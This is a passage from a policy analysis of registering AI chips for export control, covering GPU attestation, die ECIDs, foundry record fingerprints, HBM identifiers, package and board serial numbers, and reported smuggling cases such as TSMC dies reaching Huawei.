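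Much of this description is only as reliable as the operator. The machine ID comes from a text file on the server's disk, which an administrator can edit. The service groups servers into "compute zones" that represent physical or cloud locations, but NVIDIA's *Inventory* instructs the operator to supply the zone when enrolling a server. For export control, NVIDIA needs more reliable evidence of location than the operator's entry. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system judges location from server data and communication delays.

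Fleet Intelligence's strongest evidence is its attestation check, which runs daily or on demand. NVIDIA offers the check only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Fleet Intelligence also monitors Hopper GPUs, but for those GPUs an auditor has only what the software reports. This is a serious gap because Hopper includes the H100, which smugglers have sought for years. The gap is a limit of the service, since Hopper GPUs can sign evidence through other NVIDIA tools.

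The service also can't distinguish a stolen GPU from one that is broken or switched off, because all three stop reporting. A GPU that its owner never enrolled doesn't appear at all. To notice it, somebody has to compare the enrolled GPUs with sales records, which NVIDIA and its distributors have. NVIDIA says it will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent can write its data to local storage as a spreadsheet-style table, so auditors could ask an operator for that file instead of going through NVIDIA's cloud.

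### A sample record for one GPU

The record below is for one GPU in an NVL72, with invented values. The last column gives the likely effect of moving the whole compute tray, undamaged, to a different rack.

| Field | Value | After the tray moves |
|---|---|---|
| Board serial number | EX24100731 | Same |
| GPU UUID | GPU-5f0c1a72-3b9e-4d16-8a2f-90c7e4b1d358 | Same |
| Per-device identifier | 0x3a7d10c95be2468f | Same |
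| Board part number | 000-EX200-0001 | Same |
| GPU part number | 0000-EX1-A1 | Same |
| Chassis serial number | EXRACK0042 | Different |
| Slot number | 21 | Depends on the new slot |
| Tray index | 12 | Depends on the new slot |
| Host ID | 1 | Same |
| Module ID | 2 | Same |
| Fabric GUID | 0x9c41e07ab35d2f68 | NVIDIA doesn't say |
| Certificate fingerprint | 7be1 40f2 c09d | Same |
| Last signed answer | 3 December 2026, passed | Ask for a new one |

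The slot number is nine higher than the tray index because the rack's nine switch trays come before this tray in the slot count. An inspector can use this to check the record quickly. In a standard NVL72, every tray on the far side of the switches should show the same difference, assuming both counts start from the same number.

The other GPU on the same Superchip may have the same board serial number, but its UUID, per-device identifier, module ID and certificate will differ. The record leaves out the board ID, the PCI address and the server's name, all of which can change without the hardware being moved.

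If the next filing shows the same UUID with a new board serial number, somebody may have soldered the package onto another board, rewritten the board's memory or edited the file. The inspector can send a new nonce. If the reply comes with the certificate on record, the original GPU is still in use and only the new serial number needs explaining.

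## Registering the die

The case for registering dies is that each die can have an identity before it leaves the foundry, and so before anyone can divert it. By the time a GPU can sign its first answer, its dies have passed from the foundry to a packager, a board maker and a server maker, and others from the same batch could have been diverted at any of these steps. The identity is in the silicon, so nobody can peel it off like a label.

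### How a die gets its number

The ECID (electronic chip ID) is a number that the manufacturer burns into the die. nacicankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* explains that it typically encodes the wafer lot, the wafer number and the die's coordinates on the wafer. A lot is a batch of wafers, usually up to 25, that moves through the factory together. A decoded ECID might read "lot K7182, wafer 13, column 4, row 6". Only one die can come from that spot, so the foundry doesn't need to check for duplicates. Two foundries could still choose the same lot code, so a registry should store the manufacturer's name with each number.

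The foundry writes the ECID during wafer test, when it touches fine needles to the contacts on each die to check whether the die works. The test machine blows some of the die's fuses and leaves the rest intact, and the pattern encodes the number in binary. Someone with access to a chip might spoil its number by blowing more fuses, but substituting a chosen number would take specialised laboratory work on the exposed silicon. According to nacicankaya, analysis laboratories can check whether anyone has opened and resealed a package.

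An inspector can read an ECID without opening the chip's package by using the test access port, a set of four or five pins through which engineers test chips on a board. The inspector connects an adapter and sends an instruction that selects the ECID, and the chip outputs the number one bit at a time.

All this depends on the port still working in the finished product. Designers often lock it before sale because an open port can give an attacker access to a chip's internal state. The industry standard for the port also makes the ECID function optional, and the pins may be hard to reach in a liquid-cooled tray. A regulator should ask the designer of each model whether an inspector can read the number on hardware as sold. If not, the designer could supply a table that matches each GPU's UUID to the ECIDs of its dies. Inspectors would then read only the UUID, but they would have to trust the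 table.

### A fingerprint of the foundry's records

If TSMC has kept the ECIDs of the dies it made, it has something close to a full list of the advanced AI dies produced outside China. nacicankaya proposes that TSMC keep this list secret but publish a short fingerprint of it, to protect the records from tampering by insiders. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing secrets of the company's 2-nanometre process. An employee with similar access might also be able to alter production records to hide dies that had gone to smugglers.

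The fingerprint would come from a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. The foundry computes a hash of each die's record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. The table shows a tree for four chips with invented two-character hashes. Real hashes usually have 64 characters.

| Level | What the foundry hashes | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|
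| Chip | Record of chip A | 4e |
| Chip | Record of chip B | b1 |
| Chip | Record of chip C | 97 |
| Chip | Record of chip D | 0c |
| Pair | 4e and b1 | d3 |
| Pair | 97 and 0c | 58 |
| Root | d3 and 58 | a6 |

TSMC would publish only the root, a6. If an insider later changed chip C's record, its code would no longer be 97, so the code for the pair would change, and so would the root. Anyone who recalculated the tree would get a root other than a6 and know that somebody had altered the archive.

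TSMC could also prove that one chip was on the list without revealing the others. Say an inspector finds chip C in a smuggler's crate. TSMC hands over C's record and two codes, 0c and d3. The inspector hashes the record to get 97, combines that with 0c to get 58, combines d3 with 58 to get a6, and compares the result with the published root. Even for a tree of a million chips, the proof needs only 20 codes.

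ECIDs follow a pattern, so they are easy to guess. An inspector who received chip D's code could try every likely lot, wafer and position until one produced 0c. TSMC can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

The computing would cost almost nothing, but the proposal assumes that the records exist. nacicankaya is confident that TSMC has them, writing "most definitely" in one place and "in all likelihood" in another, but cites no confirmation from the company. nacicankaya infers this from industry practice, since the ECID standard is over ten years old and a foundry would use such numbers to track its production and trace faults. The inference is reasonable for lots and wafers but less certain for individual ECIDs, because some designers hire an outside firm to test their wafers, and that firm may burn the fuses and keep the results. A regulator would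 need to ask both the foundry and the test firms what records they keep and for how long.

A fingerprint also can't restore a deleted record, so TSMC would need a second copy out of the insider's reach. And it doesn't prove that the list was complete when TSMC made it. nacicankaya considers secret omissions far-fetched, because they would have had to happen before governments had much reason to want unrecorded chips. That argument is fairly convincing for chips made years ago, but a registry law would create a reason to leave chips off the list.

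The foundry's list shows which dies it made, but someone else has to record where they went. For this, nacicankaya cites a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin in which every company in the supply chain signs the ECID when it hands over the chip. If a die went missing, the signatures would show the last company to acknowledge having it.

### The dies that reached Huawei

The best evidence for registering dies is a case in which dies left the foundry unpackaged. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a compute die made by TSMC inside the Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. According to Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, the die reportedly matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC suspended shipments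 to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

In a letter to the Commerce Department, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) treated the link as established, calling Sophgo a front company for Huawei. The letter says TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo and mentions a potential $1 billion penalty against TSMC.

Estimates of the number of dies have risen. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which heard from government officials that TSMC had made more than 2 million. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a later figure of more than 2.9 million. The committee's letter mentions "millions" of dies but cites SemiAnalysis, so it isn't separate confirmation.

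Neither figure gives the number of processors, because Huawei can use the same die in two products. The 910B uses one die, and the 910C, which CSET thinks Huawei probably intended to be twice as powerful, uses two. Huawei could therefore turn 2.9 million dies into 2.9 million 910Bs or 1.45 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues call the stock a "die bank" and say it sustained Huawei's production through 2024 and 2025. In September 2025 they expected it to run out within nine months.

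A registry of packages would have had no entries for the dies while they sat in that bank. The first entry would have been due only at packaging, and the packager was working for Huawei. A registry of dies would have had millions of open entries under Sophgo's name from the day the wafers left TSMC, and an official could then have asked Sophgo to show the finished products. After the teardown, investigators could have used an ECID from the Ascend's die to identify its lot, wafer and customer without having to match designs.

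Even so, a die registry might have missed these dies. The committee's letter describes a loophole through which Chinese companies or their fronts could lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and final user. If the registry had covered only AI chips, and TSMC had relied on its customer to identify them, Sophgo's dies would have had no entries. TSMC can't easily check this itself later. In its annual report, quoted in Evertiq's *No foolproof method to keep AI chips away from China, TSMC warns* (2025), TSMC says its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products. The registry would therefore have to select dies by a property the foundry can measure.

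### Foundry rules that already judge dies

US export officials had already adopted such a test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packagers to presume that certain dies are controlled data-centre chips, whatever the customer says. The presumption covers logic dies, which process data, made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, and a foundry always knows which process it has used.

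The January 2025 rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption. The first requires the designer to be on the Bureau's approved list or to meet the conditions for a provisional "authorized" status. The other two require the foundry or an approved packager, respectively, to package the die and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the rule raises that limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

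Foundries calculate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors that the process can fit into one square millimetre. They don't have to count the transistors or use the customer's design file, which their contracts may forbid them to analyse. If a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres counts as 27 billion. That is below the limit, but two such dies in one package total 54 billion. The Bureau had this workaround in mind. Its earlier guidance warned foundries about products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, so a customer could order a die just below that number and hire another company to build it into a more powerful package.

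A registry could use the same process test to decide which dies need an entry. It could also build on an existing reporting channel, since the rule requires foundries to report quarterly on the controlled dies they make for authorized designers. Those reports give the designer, the product, the model number if known and the quantity, but no ECIDs. They also omit the hardware that matters most to a registry, because foundries don't have to file them for approved designers, and the Bureau put NVIDIA, AMD and Cerebras on its first list of approved designers.

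For over a year it was unclear whether foundries still had to follow the rule. The worldwide licence requirement behind it first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls that the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China asked Commerce to confirm that the foundry requirements still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security retained the presumption in its November 2026 rule and made it harder to overcome. Morrison Foerster explains that the change affects designers who are neither approved nor authorized, and that the routes still open to them depend on where they or their parent companies are based.

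TSMC has responded by halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). It could previously check certain Chinese designs itself and clear those outside the controls. Its new guidance also requires closer scrutiny of customers' shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes. But these checks apply to companies and orders rather than individual dies. If a licensed customer later diverted 1,000 dies out of 100,000, the foundry's quantities would still look right, and only a list of ECIDs could show which dies were missing.

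### Dies that fail or have parts switched off

If the foundry registers every die on a wafer, many of the registered dies will never run a model. A wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest size, and some fail the wafer test. The foundry could register only those that pass, but more will break during packaging, and one faulty die can ruin a package of good ones.

Somebody has to close all these entries, and smugglers could easily claim that a missing die was scrapped. Suppose a foundry ships 1,000 registered dies, the packager reports the ECIDs of 940 that went into finished packages, and a recycler confirms that it destroyed 35. The customer has to explain the remaining 25. This check works only if the packager reports individual ECIDs, because a total of 940 could include dies from another order. The foundry's rejects need similar tracking, since a die that fails the test for one product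 may work well enough for somebody else.

Performance is harder to record at this stage. Large dies often have small defects, so designers switch off the faulty sections and still sell the die. NVIDIA's H100 die has 144 blocks of processing cores. The company enables 132 of them in the module that fastens onto a server board and 114 in the original plug-in card, so two dies of identical design can have quite different TPP figures. The registry would have to open the entry without a final figure and add one when the designer assigned the die to a product.

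Sometimes the foundry can't tell whether a die belongs in the registry. NVIDIA has used the AD102 design in both the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the L40S, a data-centre card. Under the June amendment's data-centre definition, a foundry would have to wait for NVIDIA to decide which card each die would go into, and the registry would lose much of the advantage of starting early.

### Which dies get an entry

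Modern AI processors contain several kinds of die. Compute dies do the calculations. Input-output dies move data between the compute dies, the memory and the rest of the system, although some designs build this function into the compute dies. The memory stacks also contain dies. The number of register entries for one processor therefore depends on its design and on which kinds of die the rules include.

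| Processor | Compute dies | Input-output dies | Memory stacks | Entries for compute dies | Entries with input-output dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200) | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| AMD MI300A | 6 GPU, 3 CPU | 4 | 8 | 6 or 9 | 10 or 13 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the rules also covered memory, the eight stacks in a Blackwell or an MI300 would add at least 72 entries, because each stack contains at least eight memory dies on top of a base die. The MI300 also has a silicon interposer, which does no computing but, like a compute die, is "one piece of silicon cut from a wafer".

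Registering only compute dies is the simplest choice, since no AI processor can work without at least one. But the foundry rule's process test would also include AMD's input-output dies, because TSMC makes them with a 6-nanometre process. A registry that used this test to catch misdescribed dies would need the designer to mark which dies compute. Without those marks, a fleet of 100,000 MI300X processors would have 1.2 million entries instead of 800,000. AMD's next generation, the MI350, has eight compute dies but only two input-output dies, so the count per processor would fall from 12 to ten even though the newer processor is faster.

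The MI300A raises another problem, because AMD put three CPU dies in the same package as six GPU dies. The June amendment excludes central processing units, which is easy to apply to a separate Grace CPU on an NVIDIA board. For the MI300A, the regulator would have to decide whether the exclusion applies to individual dies inside a covered product, which changes the number of dies counted per package by three.

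Cerebras, an American company, keeps most of the wafer in one piece. Its WSE-3 is a single square of silicon about 21.5 centimetres on each side, with roughly the area of 400 MI300X compute dies. The foundry prints it as 84 separate fields, each the size of an ordinary large die, and adds wiring across the gaps where a saw would normally cut. Defining a die by the cut gives the WSE-3 one entry, whereas defining it by what the foundry prints would give 84 entries for a part that nobody can divide and still use. Its ECID would need only the lot and wafer number, because no other processor comes from the same wafer.

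## Registering the package and its memory

An AMD MI300X contains eight compute dies, four input-output dies and eight memory stacks, but a registry of packages needs only one entry for it. By the time that entry is created, the packager has thrown away the parts that failed, and nobody has to decide which kinds of die count. The package is also the first part in the supply chain that works as an accelerator. It still needs a board, power and a cooler, but it already contains the circuits that do the calculations and the memory that feeds them.

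### How packaging binds the parts

TSMC packages most large AI processors by a method it calls CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". The work goes roughly in this order:

1. The foundry tests the compute dies, and the memory makers test each finished stack. Micron ships HBM2E, an older generation of the memory, as a "known good stacked die", and its customers hire an assembly firm to join it to the processor.
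2. The packager solders the compute dies and memory stacks to the interposer and seals the joints with resin.
3. The packager solders the interposer to the larger base, called the substrate, and tests the result.

AMD binds the dies in the MI300 even more tightly. The compute dies sit on top of the input-output dies and connect to them through direct copper-to-copper bonds, so that joint has no solder for a workshop to melt.

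Once the resin has hardened, replacing one bad part is rarely worth trying, because the heat and force could damage the parts around it. The packager normally discards the whole package. If a package has two compute dies and eight memory stacks, and each of the ten joints succeeds 99% of the time, only about 90% of packages would work. Most of the failed packages would be discarded with nine good parts in them, which is why manufacturers test the parts thoroughly before joining them.

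If memory fails later, in a data centre, the operator can also lose the whole package. Vatsal Patel (2024), in *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500*, an article for the chip-design software company Cadence, writes that if anything is wrong with the HBM, "the whole SOC becomes useless" (SOC, or "system on chip", means the processor here). This slightly overstates the problem, because the hardware can work around some faults. The HBM standard from JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, lets the processor route signals around a broken connection and make the change permanent. NVIDIA's GPUs can also replace faulty rows of memory with spare ones, and NVIDIA's nvidia-smi program can list the affected rows. These repairs don't change any parts, so a registry can ignore them.

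A package's identity therefore outlives almost every repair, even a move to another board.

### Reported exceptions

The main reported exception involves memory. US export controls restrict loose HBM, but it could still go to China in a package with a slow enough processor. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that CoAsia Electronics, which distributes Samsung's HBM in Greater China, shipped HBM2E to the chip-design firm Faraday. The assembly company SPIL then packaged the memory with a cheap 16-nanometre logic die, and Faraday sent the packages to China, where companies could recover the memory by desoldering it.

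The article infers that the packages used very weak, low-temperature solder to make the memory easy to remove. If that is correct, the packages were designed for the memory to be removed, and they provide little evidence about whether a workshop could recover working HBM from an ordinary GPU. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a Micron stack that the firm extracted from an NVIDIA accelerator. But TechInsights studied the stack by cutting cross-sections and stripping away layers, which made it impossible to reuse.

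A registry of accelerators would probably not have included the Faraday packages anyway, because a cheap 16-nanometre die falls well below any sensible performance threshold. The case is therefore a weak objection to using the package as the unit for GPUs, but it shows that scarce memory can be shipped inside packages that fall below the registry's threshold.

The TSMC dies that reached Huawei through Sophgo are a different sort of exception, because they had no package when they left the foundry. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC and SK Hynix’* relays a Bloomberg report that a TechInsights teardown of the Ascend 910C found TSMC dies alongside HBM2E from both Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei could buy loose dies and memory and have them packaged together for the first time, without breaking up a registered package.

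There is no comparable public case of a company taking working compute dies out of finished AI packages and building new packages with them. A registry should still have a rule for this, which would close the old entry, open a new one, and record which dies moved. Otherwise a workshop could report a package as scrapped and reuse its dies under a new identity.

### What a memory stack can report about itself

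An HBM stack has its own serial number. JEDEC's second-generation standard requires each stack to hold an 82-bit identification record, which includes the fields below.

| Field | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 4 bits | A code for Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron |
| Manufacturing location | 4 bits | The maker's own code |
| Year | 8 bits | Years since 2011 |
| Week | 8 bits | Week of manufacture |
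| Serial number | 34 bits | A number unique to the device |
| Density | 4 bits | Memory capacity |
| Stack height | 1 bit | Eight layers, or two to four |

Thirty-four bits allow about 17 billion serial numbers, which is plenty. The manufacturing date could be just as useful to an investigator. The US introduced controls on loose HBM in December 2024, so a stack made in 2025 and found in a Huawei processor could not have come from a stockpile that Huawei built before the controls. Patel's article describes a unique device ID in HBM generations up to HBM3, though a regulator should get the exact layout for each generation.

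Reading the record is harder than storing it. The stack outputs it through a test connection called an IEEE 1500 port, but ASSET InterTech's *How 3D stacks are being tested today* explains that the processor beside an HBM stack has to supply the port's control signals. An inspector would therefore need software from the GPU's designer, and nvidia-smi doesn't normally print identifiers for memory stacks. The record is also a number with no cryptographic signature, so an operator who controls the software could report a false one.

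### Whether to register memory separately

The case for tracking HBM is that its supply can limit how many accelerators a country builds. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks before the controls, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C packages. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* also says that Huawei mainly uses stockpiled memory, mostly from Samsung, and guesses that Chinese makers could produce enough in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to NVIDIA's H100. An official who knew how many stacks were available could calculate the maximum number of finished processors without finding any of them.

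Registering every installed stack separately would still not be worth the effort. A fleet of 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would need 800,000 more entries, for parts that no data-centre technician can remove and no inspector can easily read. The holder would learn nothing from them that it couldn't already tell from the model number, since each model has a known number of stacks.

US export law already separates the two situations. Loose HBM has its own paragraph in the control list, 3A090.c. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies covers the processors but excludes that paragraph. This makes sense because a loose stack can't do any computing in a data centre.

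A registry could follow the same division by tracking loose memory in bulk and recording installed memory under the package. Suppose memory makers report delivering 1,000,000 stacks to a packager, and the packager reports 120,000 finished packages with eight stacks each. Those packages account for 960,000 stacks. The packager must then show that the other 40,000 are in its warehouse or went to a recycler.

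The packager should report every product that contains HBM, even those too slow to need a registry entry. Otherwise, the Faraday packages would look like missing stock or not appear at all. The packager could also file the stack serial numbers as component records if its test equipment already reads them. Those numbers would be useless for routine inspections, but an investigator who took apart a suspicious processor could use them to find the packager that last had the memory.

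### One package that looks like several devices

Inspectors who count packages with software may miscount, because a driver can present one package as several devices. AMD's older MI250X has two compute dies with separate pools of memory, and Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s CDNA 3 Compute Architecture* (2023) explains that programmers had to divide work between them as if they were two GPUs. The MI300X has eight compute dies but can appear as one GPU. An operator who replaced every MI250X with an MI300X would appear to have half as many GPUs, despite having more computing power.

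| Processor | Compute dies in the package | Devices that software normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200) | 2 | 1 |
| AMD MI250X | 2 | 2 |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 1, or up to 8 if the operator divides it |
| Google Ironwood | 2 | 2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | 2 |

Google's Ironwood TPU, announced in 2025, has two chiplets. Each has its own share of the memory, and Google's programming tools treat them as separate devices. Huawei's software does much the same with the 910C, so its CloudMatrix 384 system, which has 384 packages, would appear as 768 devices.

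The device count also depends on a setting, because operators can divide AMD's GPUs, as AMD's *GPU partitioning* describes. On newer models, a server with eight physical GPUs can present 8, 16, 32 or 64 devices, according to AMD's *GPU Partitioning Modes*.

Marketing can cause the same confusion. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reported that NVIDIA planned to start counting each compute die as a GPU, and so to call its first Rubin rack the NVL144, although the rack has 72 packages like its predecessors. NVIDIA has since gone back to the name NVL72, but the change in counting could have doubled the number of entries under a law that required companies to register "each GPU".

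The same article describes NVIDIA's plan for a later package, Rubin Ultra, with four large compute dies, two input-output chiplets and 16 memory stacks. The article predicts that the package will have two interposers on a single substrate. A registry should therefore define a package by its substrate, the base that is soldered to a board. If the registry used the interposer instead, a Rubin Ultra built this way would need two entries even though nobody could sell the halves separately.

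### Which die supplies the package's number

If a package contains a dozen dies, each with its own number, the designer has to choose what number to report for the whole package. AMD's choice is visible because the company publishes its Linux driver. In *drm/amd/pm*, a change to the code for the MI300 family, AMD engineer Lazar had the driver store a serial number for each compute die and input-output die, and use the number of the first input-output die as the identity of the complete processor. Lazar wrote the same rule into the code for a newer family. An earlier change by Lazar shows that the firmware's table has room for the serial numbers of four input-output dies, eight GPU compute dies and 12 CPU dies.

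This works well for a registry of packages, because the first input-output die is no easier to remove from the package than the other dies. It would cause trouble in a registry that lists only compute dies, because the number an MI300X reports would belong to an unregistered die. The regulator would need a table from AMD to match that number to the registered compute dies.

AMD has also changed what the driver reports for a divided package. In the patch *drm/amdkfd*, which Lazar (2025) reviewed, Eric Huang, another AMD engineer, noted that all partitions of one package had the same identifier, so programs couldn't tell them apart. The patch gave each partition the number of its own compute die. That slowed down undivided GPUs, so Huang wrote a second patch that restores the input-output die's number when the package runs as one device.

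An auditor could easily misread the result, because the same MI300X might report one number in March and eight different numbers in June with no change to the hardware. The field is called `unique_id`. The Linux kernel documentation's *Misc AMDGPU driver information* lists a separate file with the same name, which holds the physical GPU's own number. A filing rule should name the exact file and require operators to read it once for each physical package.

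An NVIDIA Blackwell GPU reports one UUID for both dies. Huawei's management software can return a number for an individual die, but public documents don't make clear whether the 910C also has a number for the package. If it doesn't, a registry could use the pair of die numbers as the package's identity, as long as it always stores them together. Google publishes no permanent number for either chiplet in an Ironwood, so Google would have to supply one from its own records.

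### One signing key or one for each die

NVIDIA hasn't explained whether a Blackwell package has one signing key for attestation or two. But its programming library returns one certificate chain for each GPU it lists, so the package appears to an outside checker to have one key.

A signature from one die proves that this die is present, but not that the other die is the one the packager put beside it. I expect this gap to matter very little for an operator's yearly inspection if the packaging is sound, since the operator can't swap the second die.

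Only the packager could put an unrecorded die next to a recorded one, and separate keys would mainly help to check the packager's reports.

### Standards that would let each chiplet prove itself

Engineers already have most of what they need to check dies individually. They developed it largely for security, because a company that buys chiplets from several suppliers wants to know that each one is genuine.

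DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, specifies how a die derives its keys. Each die holds a unique secret. When the die starts up, its hardware combines this secret with a hash of the first piece of firmware and derives keys from the result. If somebody has altered that firmware, the die derives different keys, and a checker will notice.

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), from the standards body DMTF, defines the messages that two devices exchange during attestation. Caliptra, a project started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is an open-source circuit design that chip makers can build into their dies to support attestation. UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express) is a standard connection between chiplets from different companies. Version 2.0, released in 2024, added an optional system that lets one chiplet find and manage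 the others.

Together, they could produce a signed parts list:

1. The regulator sends a nonce to the package's main die.
2. The main die uses SPDM to challenge each of the other dies over the links inside the package.
3. Each die signs its reply with a key that it derived from its own secret.
4. The main die collects the replies, signs the whole set and returns it.
5. The regulator compares the certificates with the list that the packager filed.

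Caliptra gives a die an initial identity, which stays the same for life, and a second identity that an owner can renew. The registry would have to store the certificate for the initial identity, because a record of the second would no longer match the die after a new owner renewed that identity.

SPDM is the furthest along. NVIDIA has used it for GPU attestation since the Hopper generation, but that check covers the GPU as a whole. The first full version of Caliptra came out in 2024, too late for the MI300 or the first Blackwell GPUs, and the large AI processors mostly use their designers' private links instead of UCIe. None of the companies in the table above publishes a way for an outsider to challenge the compute dies in a package one at a time.

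Chipmakers have little commercial reason to give each die its own key. NVIDIA designs both dies in a Blackwell package and can check them at the factory, so per-die keys would solve a problem that its customers don't have. HBM would need further work, because the identification record in JEDEC's second-generation HBM standard has no signing key. A registry that starts in the next few years should accept one key per package and ask the packager for the list of dies.

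### Missing serial numbers and hidden markings

The most practical objection to registering packages is that an inspector often can't see any number on them. Makers usually mark a package with a model and production code, but they don't necessarily print a serial number that an outsider can look up. In a working server, the marking is also under a cooler, so a technician would have to remove the cooler, clean off the thermal paste and then reassemble it all. Nobody would agree to this for thousands of GPUs, and the process might break some of them.

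The inspector doesn't need the marking if the GPU works, because the package can report its number electronically and, on recent NVIDIA models, sign a reply. On AMD hardware, the package's number is easier to get than the board's. The Linux kernel documentation lists `unique_id` for every GPU since the generation it calls GFX9, but a board serial number only for "certain server cards". AMD's driver can also put the package's number in the serial-number field by default, so a form that asks for a board number may receive a package number instead. The regulator should check which number it has before comparing the filing with a label.

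A package travels from the packager to the board maker without a cooler, which makes it easier to inspect by eye, but it can't yet be queried over a network. A printed code containing the registered number would be most useful at this stage, and the packager could add one with the laser it already uses for the model name. Counterfeiters know how to grind off a marking and print another, so customs officers should use the code only to find the registry entry, and test a few packages electronically if they have doubts.

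Broken GPUs are harder to check because they may not start up and their markings are under the cooler. An inspector can still find the entry from the board's label, but the entry may be out of date. Since the last filing, a workshop could have put a dead package on the board and kept the working one. If the stakes justify it, the inspector can have the cooler removed or ask the maker to read the ECIDs through the test port. For a box of 500 dead GPUs, checking a random sample of 20 this way would probably discourage an operator from filling the box with scrap.

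## Registering the board or the server

Data centres receive AI hardware as boards or complete servers, and the invoices list the numbers on those products. A registry of either could start from records that sellers and repair departments already keep. But companies designed these records for sales and warranty claims, where most customers have no reason to cheat.

### Boards on top of boards

NVIDIA sells the H100 in several forms, including a plug-in card with one GPU and a module, slightly larger than a hand, that also carries one GPU and attaches to a larger board. This **baseboard** holds eight modules and the switch chips that link them. NVIDIA sells it to server makers with all eight modules installed, under the name HGX, and AMD sells the MI300X in a similar arrangement. The baseboard and each module have their own serial numbers, so a set of eight GPUs comes with nine serial numbers.

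| Product | GPU packages | Entries if every board counts | Entries if only boards with a soldered GPU count |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 plug-in card | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HGX H100 baseboard with its modules | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| MI300X baseboard with its modules | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| GB200 Superchip | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GB200 NVL4 board | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to register only boards that have a GPU package soldered directly to them, as in the last column. This rule excludes the baseboard, and a clerk can tell from a parts list which boards need an entry. The number of GPUs per entry still varies, because the Superchip has two and the NVL4, a board for scientific supercomputers, has four. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would need 100,000 entries if they were on modules, 50,000 if they were on Superchips and 25,000 if they were on NVL4 boards.

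NVIDIA sells the baseboard as one item, and registering it would take one entry instead of eight for its GPU modules. But a technician can remove a module without soldering, and hobbyists already buy adapters that let one module from an older NVIDIA server run in an ordinary computer. A baseboard's entry could therefore stay open at a data centre after its eight GPUs had gone to eight different buyers.

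### What the warranty adds

Makers put a serial number on a board mainly to identify it if it is returned. If a card fails, the owner quotes the number, and the vendor looks up the sale and decides whether to repair or replace the card. An owner who moves the label to another card could lose a replacement worth tens of thousands of dollars. The vendor also has a dated record of the board's first buyer and, after a claim, of who had it later. A registry would have to build that record from scratch for dies or packages.

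NVIDIA specifies the design of its own data-centre boards, so a regulator could get most of the serial numbers from one company. Gaming cards would be harder to cover because ASUS, MSI and several other companies buy GPU packages from NVIDIA, put them on boards of their own design, and number those boards in their own ways. Two companies could use the same serial number, so each entry would also need the board maker's name.

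Buyers of smuggled hardware have little warranty coverage to lose. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* quotes NVIDIA's statement that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Their owners use independent repair shops instead. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China repaired banned NVIDIA GPUs, including H100s. These shops have no duty to tell NVIDIA which boards they have worked on, so the warranty record is least complete for smuggled hardware, which export regulators most want to find.

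### GPUs that move to new boards

A board number identifies a GPU only while the GPU stays on that board. Chinese workshops have been moving GPUs to new boards as a business, and the best-known example is NVIDIA's RTX 4090.

NVIDIA sold the RTX 4090, a gaming card, with 24 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the AI models it can run. The memory consists of separate chips on the board, around the GPU package. A workshop can remove the package, solder it to a new board with room for twice as many memory chips, and sell the result as a 48-gigabyte card for AI work. Reports of Chinese factories dismantling RTX 4090s in bulk appeared in late 2023, soon after the United States restricted the card's export to China. In 2025 the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus filmed a Chinese repair shop doing the conversion for a documentary on the GPU black market.

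Each conversion would create two errors in a registry of boards. The old board would keep its number and its open entry although it no longer had a GPU, and the new board would have a GPU but no entry. The old boards aren't always recycled. Repair technicians have opened second-hand RTX 4090s that looked complete and found no GPU or memory under the cooler. An inspector who read the label on such a card would count it as a working GPU.

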